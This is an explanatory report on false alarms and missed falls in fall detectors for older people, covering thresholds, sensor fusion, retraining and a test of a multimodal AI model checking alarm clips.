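Switching to a better model can prevent more false alarms than changing the threshold. With *c* at 10, QUANT caught 89% of falls with 1.68 false alarms an hour, while another model, Catch22, caught 88% with 3.60.

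The best threshold depends on the model. With *c* at 1, it was 0.44 for QUANT and 0.82 for the neural network ResNet. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a similar problem in software that detects fire in images. To miss no more than 5% of fires, one model needed a threshold of about 0.28 and another 0.42, so the usual 0.5 was too high for both. The paper's method starts from an acceptable miss rate, which a care home might find easier to state than a value for *c*. But a strict target can cause many more false alarms. With a 5% target, the software wrongly reported fire in 1.2% to 3.0% of harmless images. With a 1% target, the worst of the three alarm rules did so in about 20%.

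A threshold chosen on one group can work on another. Aderinola and colleagues tested the threshold for *c* = 2 on 21 falls from nine people whose data they had not used before. QUANT caught 19 of the falls and raised four false alarms, whereas at the usual threshold it caught 16 and raised two false alarms. With so few falls, each one changes the sensitivity by about five percentage points.

### What the cost rule means when falls are rare

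The rule adds up false alarms and missed falls, so its result depends heavily on how common falls are. These recordings contain three falls an hour.

A resident who falls twice a year and wears a detector for 14 hours a day has one fall per 2,550 hours of wear, on average, which is roughly 7,700 times as long as one recording. At the same false-alarm rate, the detector would raise about 7,700 times as many false alarms per fall. The threshold that is best for *c* = 2 in the recordings would therefore be best for this resident only if a missed fall were as bad as about 15,000 false alarms.

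If the home instead considers a missed fall 50 times as bad as a false alarm (*c* = 50), it would be better off without QUANT at a threshold of 0.50. QUANT would catch 1.5 of the resident's falls a year, which would justify 75 false alarms, but it would raise about 1,800. The trunk sensor that Scheurer and colleagues tuned on real falls would catch 1.6 falls a year and raise about nine false alarms, which is worthwhile for any *c* above about 6.

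Aderinola and colleagues warn that their false-alarm rates may not apply to ordinary life. The rates could well be lower over a whole day, which includes more rest than the minutes around a fall. But even at a tenth of the measured rate, QUANT would raise about 180 false alarms a year for this resident, still more than twice what the home would accept.

### Who should set the cost ratio?

Aderinola and colleagues leave the choice of *c* to whoever deploys the detector. Palmerini and colleagues write that the right balance between sensitivity and false alarms depends on the service. A research project can aim for maximum sensitivity because its staff call participants to check each alarm. A home alarm needs to produce fewer false alarms, because they may lead users to stop using it.

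The manufacturer of a consumer watch makes most of this decision. Apple lets users keep fall detection on all the time or only during workouts, and turns it on automatically for people aged 55 and over. Its instructions don't describe a way to adjust the sensitivity.

A missed fall mainly harms the wearer, while other people deal with most of the false alarms. If makers published the whole curve of missed falls against false alarms, a care home could choose a setting with its residents, taking into account how many staff are on duty at night.

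Whoever chooses *c* can't make it very high without defeating its purpose. The cost rule treats every false alarm as equally costly, and it assumes that somebody answers every real alarm. If false alarms make people less likely to respond, a detected fall can go unanswered:

share of falls answered = sensitivity × share of real alarms answered

Lowering QUANT's threshold from 0.50 to 0.07 raises its sensitivity from 75% to 94%. That gain disappears if the extra false alarms make people about a fifth less likely to answer a real alarm.

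In the experiment by Bliss, most students answered about the same share of alarms as were real. If carers responded this way to QUANT's alarms in these recordings, they would answer 65% of all falls at a threshold of 0.50 and 66% at 0.36, but only 55% at 0.19 and 43% at 0.07. The threshold of 0.07, which detects the most falls, would then leave the most people without help. Carers may behave differently from students, especially if they can check an alarm quickly, so these percentages only illustrate the effect. A home that records responses could account for this effect by counting falls as missed when their alarms go unanswered, and then applying the rule.

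### Merging alarms that belong together

How researchers count alarms can also change which model looks best. In the usual test, they cut out a window of data around each known fall, take other windows from the rest of the recording, and count every misclassified window as an error.

*costream* instead runs the detector over the whole recording without using the time of the fall. The model scores a window of 3 to 60 seconds as it moves along the signal one second at a time. Each moment gets the highest score of any window that covers it, and a continuous stretch above the threshold counts as one episode. The software merges episodes less than 60 seconds apart into a single alarm, because several alerts within a minute amount to one event for a monitoring service. An alarm counts as correct if it overlaps the period from one second before the impact to 20 seconds after it.

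Aderinola and colleagues compared the two methods in 20 settings, combining four window lengths with five ways of dividing the participants into training and test groups. QUANT was the best model overall under both methods, but in six settings the top model differed between them. In five of those six, QUANT came first in the usual test, while ResNet or a third model, MiniRocket, came first in the continuous test.

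The main reason seems to be that some models make their mistakes in bursts. In the continuous test, ResNet wrongly classified about six windows for every false alarm, while QUANT wrongly classified 1.09. The usual test would count six errors where a carer would receive one call. Most of the bursts occurred with windows of 30 or 60 seconds. With the shorter windows that worked best, the two methods gave similar results, so this matters to a buyer mainly when comparing detectors that use long windows.

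Merging alarms within a minute doesn't help if the same harmless situation keeps setting off the detector. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged home robot that starts a 60-second safety check when a person seems to be lying down or has their eyes closed. If the person says "okay", the robot ignores that condition until it ends, so an afternoon nap leads to one check instead of several. However, someone who sleeps through the check would still trigger an emergency.

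A system can also raise more than one alarm for the same fall. In *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization*, Ryu and Jung (2026) found that video models sometimes reported a new fall while someone was still lying on the floor from an earlier one. They counted this as an error, but a second alert could be useful if nobody has come to help yet.

### Waiting before raising the alarm

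A detector can also keep monitoring after an impact before raising an alarm. In *Reading from the Black Box*, Schwickert, Klenk and colleagues studied sensor recordings of real falls. The median resting time was 10.5 seconds for people who got up again and 34.5 seconds for those who did not. The study's 24.5-second cut-off, which Palmerini and colleagues later adopted, was only moderately accurate at predicting who would not get up (AUC 0.796).

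Waiting 25 seconds, or even a minute, before sending an alarm adds little to a long lie of an hour. It would prevent alarms for many people who get up immediately after a fall, and for ordinary jolts after which the wearer keeps walking.

Hospital monitors can sound far fewer alarms if they wait briefly before alerting staff to problems that usually correct themselves. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of blood-oxygen alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* simulated different delays and thresholds using records from 3,430 patients. With an alarm limit of 85% oxygen, increasing the delay from 20 to 40 seconds cut alarms from 4.8 to 2.7 per patient per day. With a 30-second delay, lowering the limit from 87% to 85% cut them from 9.6 to 3.7.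 Fall detectors probably gain less from a delay, because many harmless movements end with the person sitting or lying still.

The greater danger of waiting for stillness is missing people who need help but keep moving. *Fall incidents unraveled* analysed video of 26 real falls by three frail older people, none of whom could get up unaided. Two of them fell 18 times in total and lay still afterwards. The third fell eight times and was mostly active on the floor, shuffling around or calling for help. A detector that waited for stillness could have missed most of that person's falls.

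In the recordings Schwickert and colleagues studied, people who tried and failed to get up moved their trunks more than those who succeeded, with a median total movement of 308 degrees compared with 76. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), but it suggests that a detector should wait for signs that the person is upright again and raise the alarm if there are none, even if the person is moving. This matters most for very old people, since those followed by Fleming and Brayne could not get up without help after 66% of their falls.

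Ngu, Metsis and colleagues (2022) reject the stillness rule for similar reasons in *Personalized Watch-based Fall Detection Using a Collaborative Edge-Cloud Framework*. They point out that people with Parkinson's disease, a seizure or an injury may keep moving after a fall, and that nobody knows how many older people keep moving. Apple accepts this risk in its watch, which waits for stillness before it calls for help automatically.

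### A threshold for each person

People move differently, so a threshold that suits one wearer may raise constant false alarms for another. The watch software by Ngu and colleagues averages its model's last 20 scores and reports a fall if the average exceeds 0.3. As it collects data from a wearer, it trains a new model and looks for the threshold that catches 95% of falls while keeping the share of alarms that are false as low as possible. It replaces the old model only if the new one does better.

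The software also accounts for how active the wearer is by retraining the model if more than 2% of sudden spikes in acceleration caused false alarms. A gardener and someone who sits most of the day can therefore have very different numbers of false alarms without either model needing to be retrained. But the falls in the test data are staged, so the model may catch far fewer than 95% of the wearer's real falls.

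The evidence for personal settings is mostly positive but limited. According to *Analysis of Android Device-Based Solutions for Fall Detection*, a 2015 review, personal thresholds reduced false alarms in one early study, but the four people in it still had more than one false alarm a day.

Beyond adjusting the threshold, a detector can be trained on one person's movements. *The Effect of Personalization on Smartphone-Based Fall Detectors* (Medrano, Plaza and colleagues, 2016) tested a simple method that needs no recordings of falls. It stores examples of a person's everyday movements and reports a fall when a new movement resembles none of them. On average, it mistook 6.2% of ordinary movements for falls when the examples came from other people and 2.9% when they came from the wearer.

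The ten participants were aged 20 to 42, and all their falls were staged. Personal training helped some of them more than others. For one, the share of misclassified movements dropped from 20% to under 3%, while for another it rose from 6.2% to 6.8%. Results also varied in *Online Fall Detection Using Wrist Devices*, where personal models beat a shared one for 10 of 14 people but were much less consistent. Personal training therefore seems most useful for people whose movements differ a lot from everyone else's.

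### Retraining on false alarms

A detector's mistakes can also serve as training data. In 2025, a team at Texas State University retrained the wrist-and-hip detector mentioned earlier, which they had first trained on staged falls and scripted activities by 16 students. Ten students used it at home for three hours a day over three days and marked each alert as a fall or a false alarm. The team added these alerts to the training data, and the same students tried the new version and reported at most about two false alarms an hour. The team also measured better sensitivity and fewer errors.

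The more useful test involved eight other people, aged 60 to 92, who also wore the detector at home for three hours a day over three days. The four with the original version averaged 15, 19, 20 and 21 false alarms a day, and the four with the retrained version averaged 2, 4, 2 and 3. The retrained version therefore gave just under one false alarm an hour, compared with about six for the original, a gap large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. But even at the lower rate, someone who wore the detector for 14 hours would have about 13 false alarms a day. The test also provides little evidence about sensitivity, since the only incidents were three near falls by one person, all of which the detector reported.

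Retraining a detector on everything it records can make it miss more falls. When the Texas team also added the ordinary movements that had not set off an alarm, the share of alarms that were real rose to 99%, but the detector caught only 54% of the staged falls, compared with 93% when they added only the alerts. Training on thousands of examples of normal movement had made the detector less likely to report any fall, much as a higher threshold would.

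In a follow-up study, *Personalized Fall Detection by Balancing Data with Selective Feedback Using Contrastive Learning*, Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) collected 18 hours of feedback from each of ten people and built a separate model for each. When they added all of a person's feedback, sensitivity dropped from about 80% to 41% over successive rounds of retraining. Sensitivity rose to 88% when they grouped similar movements and kept only the most abrupt examples from each group, about a fifth of the data.

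Yasmin and colleagues raised the model's average F-measure from 0.73 to 0.91 by retraining it from scratch. Adjusting only its upper layers, which needs much less computing, gave 0.71 or 0.78, depending on the method. Their results can't show how often false alarms would disturb a wearer, because the falls in their training data were staged and they don't report false alarms per hour.

Room sensors can be improved by training on their mistakes in the same way. *SiFall* (2023) detects falls from changes in radio signals. One person lived and worked in the test room for three days while the model updated itself, and false alarms dropped from nine on the first day to two on the second and one on the third. Most of the early false alarms happened when the person sat on the sofa. In a later test, the system detected about 94% of staged falls but missed a fall that involved rolling out of bed.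 Testing with one person in one room is too limited to show how well the system would work with visitors or new furniture.

A camera in a new building starts with no local recordings of falls. Ryu and Jung combined nine sets of fall videos and tested six models on each set after training them on the other eight. This raised the average AUC of the three models that work with both images and language from 0.82 to 0.91, from 0.88 to 0.95 and from 0.94 to 0.96. When they then gave each model five clips of falls and five of other activities from the new setting, the earlier training still clearly helped four of the six models. When they used all the available local training clips, it clearly helped only two. Varied recordings from elsewhere are therefore most valuable when a site has few of its own. The study also found that results depended strongly on the threshold.

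A detector prompts users for feedback when it raises an alarm, so the falls it misses can go unreported. The Texas team's app has a button for reporting a missed fall, but someone who is unconscious or confused can't press it. Ryu and Jung suggest staff also review samples of video from periods without alerts. Even with perfect reporting, a person who falls twice a year would supply only two real examples a year.

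New kinds of false alarm also keep appearing. Ngu and colleagues describe an earlier system that stored the movements that triggered each wearer's false alarms and ignored similar ones later. Most of the stored movements never occurred again, so the collection kept growing without preventing many new false alarms. Short trials can't show how far this limits retraining. The eight older people in Texas each wore the detector for nine hours, long enough to show a drop from six false alarms an hour to one, but far too short to test whether any detector could reach one a month.

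## Does combining several sensors help?

A second sensor can remove most of a detector's false alarms if different movements trigger false alarms in each sensor, but none if the same movements trigger them in both. In a 2026 test on staged falls, adding floor sensors to a camera cut false alarms from 11 to two but caused three more missed falls. Few researchers have tested such combinations on real falls or in older people's homes.

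### Raw data, features or decisions

Software can combine signals at three levels. At the raw-data level, all the readings go into one model. Yasmin and colleagues did this with their wrist-and-hip detector, joining three acceleration readings from the watch and three from the phone into a row of six numbers for each moment.

Software can combine sensors at the feature level by reducing each signal to a few measures, such as impact force and loss of height, and feeding them all into one classifier. It can also combine them at the decision level, where separate software for each sensor decides whether somebody has fallen and a final rule combines the decisions.

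Combining the sensors' yes-or-no decisions is the simplest method in practice because the sensors don't have to be synchronized. But it discards information, since a narrow "no" counts the same as a definite one.

### Requiring both sensors or accepting either

The final rule can require both sensors to report a fall or accept a report from either. Suppose a person makes ten fall-like movements a day, and each sensor mistakes 20% of them for falls and catches 90% of real falls.

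| | One sensor | Both must agree | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day, if errors are independent | 2 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| False alarms a day, if the same movements fool both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Falls caught, if misses are independent | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| Falls caught, if both miss the same falls | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the sensors' errors are independent, they both mistake the same movement for a fall 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so ten movements a day give 0.4 false alarms. They both detect the same fall 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

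Most real pairs of sensors will fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. When both must agree,

false alarms = first sensor's false alarms × share of those that also fool the second sensor

If half the movements that cause false alarms on the first sensor also cause them on the second, requiring both to agree cuts false alarms from two a day to one. A buyer can't work out that share from the second sensor's overall error rate, so they need a test of the two together. The same arithmetic applies when the second check is an AI model or a person.

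In the 50-resident home with 600 false alarms and 80 real ones a year, suppose a second sensor confirms 20% of the false alarms and 90% of the real ones. The home would then have 120 false alarms and 72 real ones. The share of alarms that are real would rise from 12% to 37.5%, but the home would miss 28 falls a year instead of 20. That is 60 fewer false alarms for each additional missed fall, which is worthwhile only if the home considers a missed fall less than 60 times as bad as a false alarm.

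Lowering both thresholds can recover some of the lost sensitivity. If each sensor then caught 95% of falls but misclassified 30% of fall-like movements as falls, the pair would catch 90% of falls and raise 0.9 false alarms a day, assuming the sensors' errors are independent. A single sensor at its original threshold would catch the same share of falls but would raise more than twice as many false alarms.

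### A camera and a floor that measures weight

Jacob, Saha and Sadeghi Esfahlani (2026), in *Vision–Floor Sensor Fusion for Non-Wearable Indoor Fall Detection*, combined a colour camera with four floor plates that measure load. The camera software estimates the positions of the person's joints and looks for a rapid drop or a tilting trunk. The system then looks for an impact or a spread of weight typical of a body on the floor. It raises an alarm only if the person stays down for two seconds.

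Eight healthy people aged 19 to 34 each staged ten falls and performed ten other activities, including bending, kneeling and deliberately lying down.

| | Falls caught (of 80) | False alarms (in 80 other activities) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 75 | 11 |
| Floor plates only | 67 | 5 |
| Combined | 72 | 2 |

If both sensors had to agree, the system could not catch more falls than the floor plates did alone. The combined system probably accepted weaker evidence from the floor plates once the camera had seen a possible fall. This is sensible, because confirming a suspected fall can take less evidence than suspecting one.

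Both remaining false alarms happened when someone lay down unusually fast and hard, which resembles a fall on both the camera and the floor sensors. In four of the eight missed falls, the person landed partly or wholly off the plates. The other four were slow collapses by two of the lightest participants, whose impacts were too weak to detect.

If an older person made ten movements like those in the test every day, false alarms would drop from about ten a week to one every four days. Someone who fell twice a year would still have about 90 false alarms a year and fewer than two real ones. The estimate is rough because the test script contained only five activities and few older people lie down on the floor every day.

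Jacob and colleagues set their thresholds using earlier trials with the same eight people, so the system may do worse with other people. They also did not compare their method with methods that combine raw data or features.

### Adding sensors to a worn detector

A worn detector can use a barometer to estimate how far the wearer has dropped. Air pressure rises by about 12 pascals for every metre of descent, so a sensor at the waist should measure a larger change when the wearer lands on the floor than when they drop into a chair.

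Bianchi, Redmond and colleagues (2010), in *Barometric Pressure and Triaxial Accelerometry-Based Falls Event Detection*, tested adding a barometer to an accelerometer with 20 volunteers, average age 24, who fell onto a mattress. An existing method that used only acceleration caught 75% of the falls with a specificity of 91.5%. With the barometer and a new classifier, sensitivity rose to 97.5% and specificity to 96.5%. Neither of the two decision rules could have reduced both missed falls and false alarms. The barometer helped because it supplied information that the accelerometer lacks, though some of the gain may have come from the new classifier.

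Adding a sensor doesn't guarantee both few false alarms and few missed falls. *Innovative Head-Mounted System Based on Inertial Sensors and Magnetometer* reports that a system by Sabatini and colleagues with an accelerometer, gyroscope and barometer had a specificity of 100% but detected only 80% of falls.

Yasmin and colleagues improved their model's overall accuracy by adding a second accelerometer, but not by adding gyroscopes. With a wrist accelerometer alone, the model caught 84% of staged falls, and 79% of its alarms were correct. Adding the wrist gyroscope raised the share of falls caught to 98% but lowered the share of correct alarms to 63%. The best combination was two accelerometers, on the wrist and hip, which raised the F-measure, a score that combines both percentages, from 0.81 to 0.88. Adding both gyroscopes to that pair brought it back to about 0.81.

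The model learned from only 400 staged falls, and with so few examples extra signals can add more noise than information. The two accelerometers also failed together in people's homes, where the false alarms came from going downstairs, lifting heavy objects and turning sharply while walking, which move both the hip and the wrist. In the laboratory, the hip sensor had helped to rule out hand washing because it moves only the wrist.

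### Worn sensors with cameras

A worn sensor and a camera should have less in common. Kepski and Kwolek (2016), in *Fall Detection Using Body-worn Accelerometer and Depth Maps Acquired by Active Camera*, used a worn accelerometer to flag a possible fall. A depth sensor on the ceiling, mounted on a motorised head to cover more of the room, then checked whether the person was lying down.

*Fall Detection by Deep Learning-Based Bimodal Movement and Pose Sensing*, from 2025, combined the decisions of a waist sensor and a colour camera in near darkness. The system caught 97.8% of falls and mistook 3.6% of other activities for falls. Healthy adults in their thirties to fifties staged the falls in front of a single camera. Results could differ in cluttered rooms, with several people present, or in real falls by older people.

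Researchers have also paired radar with cameras and, at the bedside, with infrared sensors. *P2MFDS* (2025), which cites this work, proposes a system with several sensors for bathrooms. Radar should help rule out a hot-water bottle, which gives off heat but doesn't move, and a thermal sensor should help rule out a dropped book, which moves but gives off little heat. This has yet to be shown in a furnished bedroom over several months.

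### The height of a sound

A microphone picks up both a slammed door and a falling body as loud thuds. Several microphones can estimate where a sound came from, because it reaches each of them at a slightly different time. Software can then discard sounds that start well above the floor.

Popescu and colleagues at the University of Missouri tested this in 2008 and found that estimating the height of a sound's source cut false alarms from 32 to 5 an hour. These rates are based on only a few dozen sounds, because the pilot recordings covered just 1.3 hours, in which a stunt actor fell 23 times. Five false alarms an hour would still be 120 a day. A height check also can't rule out the sound of a book landing on the floor.

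Li, Ho and colleagues (2014) noted that the accuracy of a circular array of eight microphones varied with its position. *Improvement of Acoustic Fall Detection using Kinect Depth Sensing* (2013) describes the array as too large to deploy easily and less accurate when other sounds interfere. The team therefore used a depth sensor to locate the source of the sound. They report significantly fewer false alarms and better detection on "real-world data".

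Other sensors can also indicate height. In *VAMPIR*, Popescu, Hotrabhavananda and colleagues built a fall detector by stacking infrared motion sensors vertically. A person who falls should disappear from the upper sensors.

### Tests with older people

Researchers have tested only a few sensor combinations on real falls. In one test, Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues gave people with multiple sclerosis a system of worn sensors and radio beacons, but the results don't show how much the beacons contributed.

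The trunk sensor that Scheurer and colleagues tuned on real falls has a thermometer, and a reading of 27 °C or lower is taken to mean that nobody is wearing it. Its false alarms dropped by more than half after the tuning, but the new software also used nine measures of acceleration instead of two, so the drop can't be attributed to the thermometer alone.

A thermometer can prevent only the false alarms that happen when nobody is wearing the device. In Chaudhuri's pendant trial, 23 of the 83 false alarms happened when the device fell or its owner put it down, so perfectly detecting whether the pendant was being worn would have removed at most 28% of them. Such a check would also be harder to build into a pendant, which often hangs outside the clothes, than into a sensor attached to the skin.

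The Missouri team hoped to use several sensors to reduce false alarms in apartments, but chose the depth camera after its two-year comparison. A single sensor that measures height above the floor may be more useful than several sensors without that measurement.

*Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* reports that care homes already use combinations of pressure mats, radar and depth cameras, but that false alarms are still frequent. *A Comparative Overview of Technological Advances in Fall Detection Systems* reports that developers promote combined sensors as a way to reduce false alarms, although many train their systems on staged falls.

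### Place, time and company

The place where a movement ends can also help identify a fall. Someone who drops quickly and lies still on a bed has probably gone to bed, while someone who does the same in the hall has probably fallen.

*Fall detection using location sensors and accelerometers* describes earlier work by Li and colleagues, whose detector was 90.1% accurate on deliberately difficult staged movements. The detector did badly on two unusual kinds of fall and on people lying down quickly. The team later added pressure sensors that showed when someone was using the furniture. A camera system can do something similar if an installer marks the bed and sofa on the image.

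A zone rule should depend on where the body ends up rather than whether furniture is nearby. Nine of the 32 real falls that Bagalà and colleagues collected involved a wall or furniture. A rule that ignored everything within half a metre of the bed could miss a person who had slid down beside it. Moving the bed also makes the marked zones wrong.

The software could use the time of day to decide how much evidence it needs. Lying down in a bedroom is normal at eleven at night, so it could require stronger evidence of a fall there than at noon. But an older person may nap at noon and walk to the toilet at three in the morning, when a fall could leave them on the floor for a long time. No published trial appears to have measured how many false alarms a time rule prevents or how many falls it causes the software to miss.

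A system can also count the people in the room. If a second person is present, the "fall" may be a carer kneeling down, and if the fall is real, that person can already call for help. This works when the second person is a nurse, but not when it is a frail husband or another resident with dementia.

Visitors can also confuse a combined system. In the system Jacob and colleagues built, when the camera detects several people, the software follows whoever takes up the most space in the image. It could therefore follow a visitor standing close to the camera instead of the resident. Jacob and colleagues tested the system with only one person in the room and have not yet worked out how it would match several people to the weights on the floor.

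### What the extra sensors cost

Each plate in the test floor covers one square metre and contains four load cells, so a 12-square-metre bedroom would need 12 plates and 48 cells. The system also needs a camera and a computer; the computer in the test had a laptop graphics processor. Someone has to calibrate the cells and replace those that fail.

Combining worn sensors puts a burden on the wearer. Yasmin and colleagues had eight older people try the watch and phone. Seven found carrying a phone near the hip inconvenient, and all eight would have preferred a coin-sized sensor.

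Adding a camera or microphone to a worn detector also reduces privacy. To limit this, Diraco, Leone and colleagues, in *A Multi-Sensor System for Fall Detection*, used a camera that records only distances and sent carers only the alarm and its confidence score. A depth or thermal sensor usually reveals less than a colour camera, but some people will still not want one in a bathroom.

More sensors also mean more failures. If each of two sensors works 95% of the time and they fail independently, both work only about 90% of the time. When both sensors must detect a fall to trigger an alarm, a flat battery in one prevents all alarms, and nobody may notice because a working fall detector is usually silent too.

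The same problem arises when a person takes off a worn sensor. In Chaudhuri's trial, the pendant was being worn during only four of the 12 falls. If the system had also used a camera and raised an alarm only when both devices detected a fall, it could have reported at most those four, however good the camera was. A safer design requires both sensors to detect a fall only while both are working and in use. Otherwise it relies on the remaining sensor, which means more false alarms during that period, and tells somebody that the other has stopped.

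## Can a general-purpose AI model check an alarm before it is sent?

A general-purpose AI model can reject most of the false alarms from a sensitive trigger, but it also rejects real falls. In an October 2026 test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reported no falls during 76 hours of ordinary life in one room. But it missed almost a third of staged laboratory falls, many of them because of one sentence in its instructions.

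### A sensitive trigger and a second look

In this design, a trigger that uses little computing power runs all the time and responds to anything that might be a fall. The system then sends a short clip to a multimodal language model, which can process video, sound and text and produces text. The system sends an alarm only if the model classifies the clip as a fall.

The model can reject an alarm but can't raise one by itself, so the system reports a fall only if both the trigger and the model detect it. If the trigger catches 90% of falls and the model confirms 70% of those, the system reports 63%. However, designers can set the trigger's threshold very low, because checking a needless clip costs about a cent and takes none of a nurse's time. The model also needs no training on falls.

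In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, Junca and Junca (2026) tested the checking stage of a prototype that monitors a bedroom with a thermal camera and a microphone. Both are founders of Senecta, which is developing the system and paid for the study.

The prototype's trigger responds to a sudden sound together with movement, or to a large movement alone. In 98 hours it fired 3,769 times, or about 38 times an hour. Many of the triggers came close together, so the system produced only 958 clips, about ten an hour. A clip usually runs from three seconds before the trigger to 15 seconds after it.

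Gemini receives each clip with a prompt, a set of written instructions. It returns where the person ended up, whether they fell, and a reason. If the person ended up on furniture, the software cancels the alarm. For any other reported fall, the device asks aloud whether the person is all right.

### Laboratory falls and ordinary life

Junca and Junca compared Gemini with two conventional detectors. One was a fixed rule that reports a fall when the top of the largest warm area in the image drops quickly and stays low. The other was a classifier that uses 23 measurements of the warm area. They developed both detectors on public thermal recordings of six adults aged 27 to 37 staging falls, holding out two of the six people for the final test.

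They then ran all three on clips recorded in the bedroom over eight days in September 2026. Members of the team staged falls there, and nine of the falls were in the camera's view. Outside the staged sessions, 76 hours of desk work, conversation and rest produced 395 clips.

| | Laboratory falls caught (of 140) | Visible falls at home caught (of 9) | Ordinary clips reported as falls (of 395) | False alarms a day |
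|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | 94% | 7 | 76 | 23.9 |
| Trained classifier | 100% | 6 | 45 | 14.2 |

In the laboratory, the rule and the classifier each wrongly reported a fall in about 1% of the clips without one. In the bedroom, the rule did so in 19% of such clips and the classifier in 11%. The comparison is a little unfair to both methods, because nobody adapted them to the room, and in small studies retraining on past false alarms has at least halved the number of false alarms.

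Gemini raised no false alarms in 76 hours, but its true rate could still be as high as 1.2 a day. That is the rate of the worn detector described earlier, which would sound about every 25 minutes in a home with 50 residents. To show that the system raises less than one false alarm a month, researchers would have to run it for three to four months without any. Someone was also in view in the bedroom for only 10% of the whole recording, so the 76 hours may contain less than eight hours of activity.

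Gemini reported one fall outside the staged sessions. Someone dropped behind the bed for about ten seconds, reappeared on hands and knees and stood up. Junca and Junca excluded that afternoon because they had been testing the device, but they decided this after seeing the model's answer. If the afternoon counts as ordinary life, the system raised one false alarm in 80 hours.

Across all six people in the laboratory recordings, Gemini missed 135 of 414 falls, and for 87 of those its written reason described a deliberate movement such as crouching or sitting down. The performers got up within seconds, which probably made some falls look controlled. Gemini detected 77% of falls when the person was still on the floor at the end of the clip, and 62% when they were already up. Falls may therefore be easier to detect when the person can't get up, although slow falls from a crouch were among the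 hardest to detect.

These figures exclude the 24 falls from bed, all of which Gemini missed. Including them lowers its sensitivity across the six people from 67% to 64%.

### One sentence in the prompt

In the prompt, the team told the model that a person who goes out of view, for example behind furniture or below the frame, has not fallen. They added this because the camera had stood low behind the bed and staged falls ended out of sight. With an earlier prompt, the model had reported many of those falls, as well as people who lay down on the floor on purpose.

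Gemini also applied the sentence to people who were partly visible. In several staged bedroom falls, the person ended up lying along the edge of the image, and Gemini rejected these falls because the person had gone "out of view". Junca and Junca then removed the sentence and changed nothing else.

| | With the sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory falls caught | 69% | 83% |
| Visible falls at home caught | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
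| Hidden falls at home caught | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Deliberate lie-downs reported as falls | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Laboratory clips without a fall reported as falls | 0 of 182 | 0 of 182 |
| Sampled clips of ordinary life reported as falls | 0 of 73 | 0 of 73 |

With the shorter prompt, Gemini caught more falls of all three kinds and raised no false alarms in the 73 sampled clips of ordinary life. Those clips represent only about 14 hours, so the true rate could still be as high as six false alarms a day. The two lie-downs also suggest that the shorter prompt could cause false alarms when someone exercises or plays with a grandchild on the floor.

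The home results are also uncertain because all nine visible falls happened on one day, and catching four of nine is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere between 14% and 79%. The team also wrote the prompt after replaying recordings from the same prototype, so the bedroom was not a fully independent test of the prompt.

A prompt sets the operating point of such a system, much as a threshold does for a conventional detector. A developer can plot a detector's results for every threshold, but each new prompt wording needs its own test, and its effect is hard to predict. In *OmniFall*, which tested video models on accidental falls from web videos, a longer task description raised one model's sensitivity from 85% to 95% but lowered its specificity from 76% to 56%. Telling the same model that it was an expert in recognising human activity raised its specificity to 81% with no loss of sensitivity.

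Junca and Junca recommend keeping such rules out of the prompt. The model would output observations, such as where the person ended up and whether the landing was visible, and ordinary software would apply the rules to them. An installer could then set one rule for a camera behind a bed and another for a camera with a view of the whole floor.

### Updates, repeated answers, delay and cost

Changing the model can affect results as much as changing the prompt. Given identical instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 86% of the held-out laboratory falls, 3.7 Flash caught 80% and 3.8 Flash caught 69%. None wrongly reported a fall in the other clips, so the older versions were better on this test. A care home whose supplier switched to the newest version could miss more falls without knowing why.

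The same model can also give different answers to the same request. Junca and Junca sent all 1,001 laboratory clips to Gemini 3.8 Flash twice, using a setting that should make it choose its most likely answer every time. The answer changed for 41 clips, nearly all of them falls, so it changed for almost one fall in ten. Counting a clip as a fall if either answer reported one raised sensitivity from 67% to 72% and added no false alarms in the laboratory.

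The model took more than 21 seconds to answer for half of the home clips, and more than 74 seconds for one in ten. Since a clip runs for 15 seconds after the trigger, a typical alarm would go out a little over half a minute after the fall. During part of the study, the service took between 50 and 170 seconds and often gave no answer. A system that depends on the service needs a rule for slow or missing answers, and sending the unchecked alarm is safer than holding it back.

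Each home clip cost about 0.9 cents to check. Ordinary life in that bedroom produced about 125 clips a day, so checking would cost roughly $415 a year per room, or about $21,000 for 50 rooms. Checking would probably cost more in a room that someone occupies all day.

The system also reduces privacy, because it sends the home clips, which contain conversations, to a commercial cloud service. Removing the sound would reveal less, but Gemini caught only two of the nine visible falls without sound, compared with four with sound. A coarser thermal image would also reveal less, but reducing it from 32 by 24 points to 8 by 6 cut the share of laboratory falls caught from 69% to 34%.

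### Accidental falls and people already on the floor

The web videos in *OmniFall* show real accidents but over-represent spectacular falls from heights or during sport. Two general-purpose models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, caught 85% and 88% of the falls without training on the task. They also reported a fall in about a fifth of the other segments. A model about a hundredth of their size, trained on staged and computer-generated falls, did about as well overall, with an F-measure of 66 compared with 68 for each larger model.

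A check like this would remove about four in five false alarms if they resembled the other segments in the videos. It would probably remove fewer in practice, because clips that have already set off a trigger look more like falls than the average clip does.

The models did much worse with people who were already on the ground after a fall, recognising only about 20% of those segments. They mostly mistook these people for people who had lain down on purpose. Each clip lasted two seconds, so it often didn't show how the person had got there. Training on computer-generated videos with longer periods on the floor helped the small model, but its F-measure was still poor, at 42 compared with 29 and 31.

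Gemini had the same weakness in the bedroom, where it reported none of the 22 clips that began with a person already on the floor after a staged fall, including clips from a simulated long lie of about 20 minutes. If the model rejects the clip of the fall itself, later clips are therefore unlikely to correct the mistake. Junca and Junca suggest separately asking whether someone is on the floor now, and for how long.

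The repeated reports that Ryu and Jung found after a fall are too rare to make up for this. In clips from more than two minutes after a fall, their models reported a new fall only 8% to 15% of the time.

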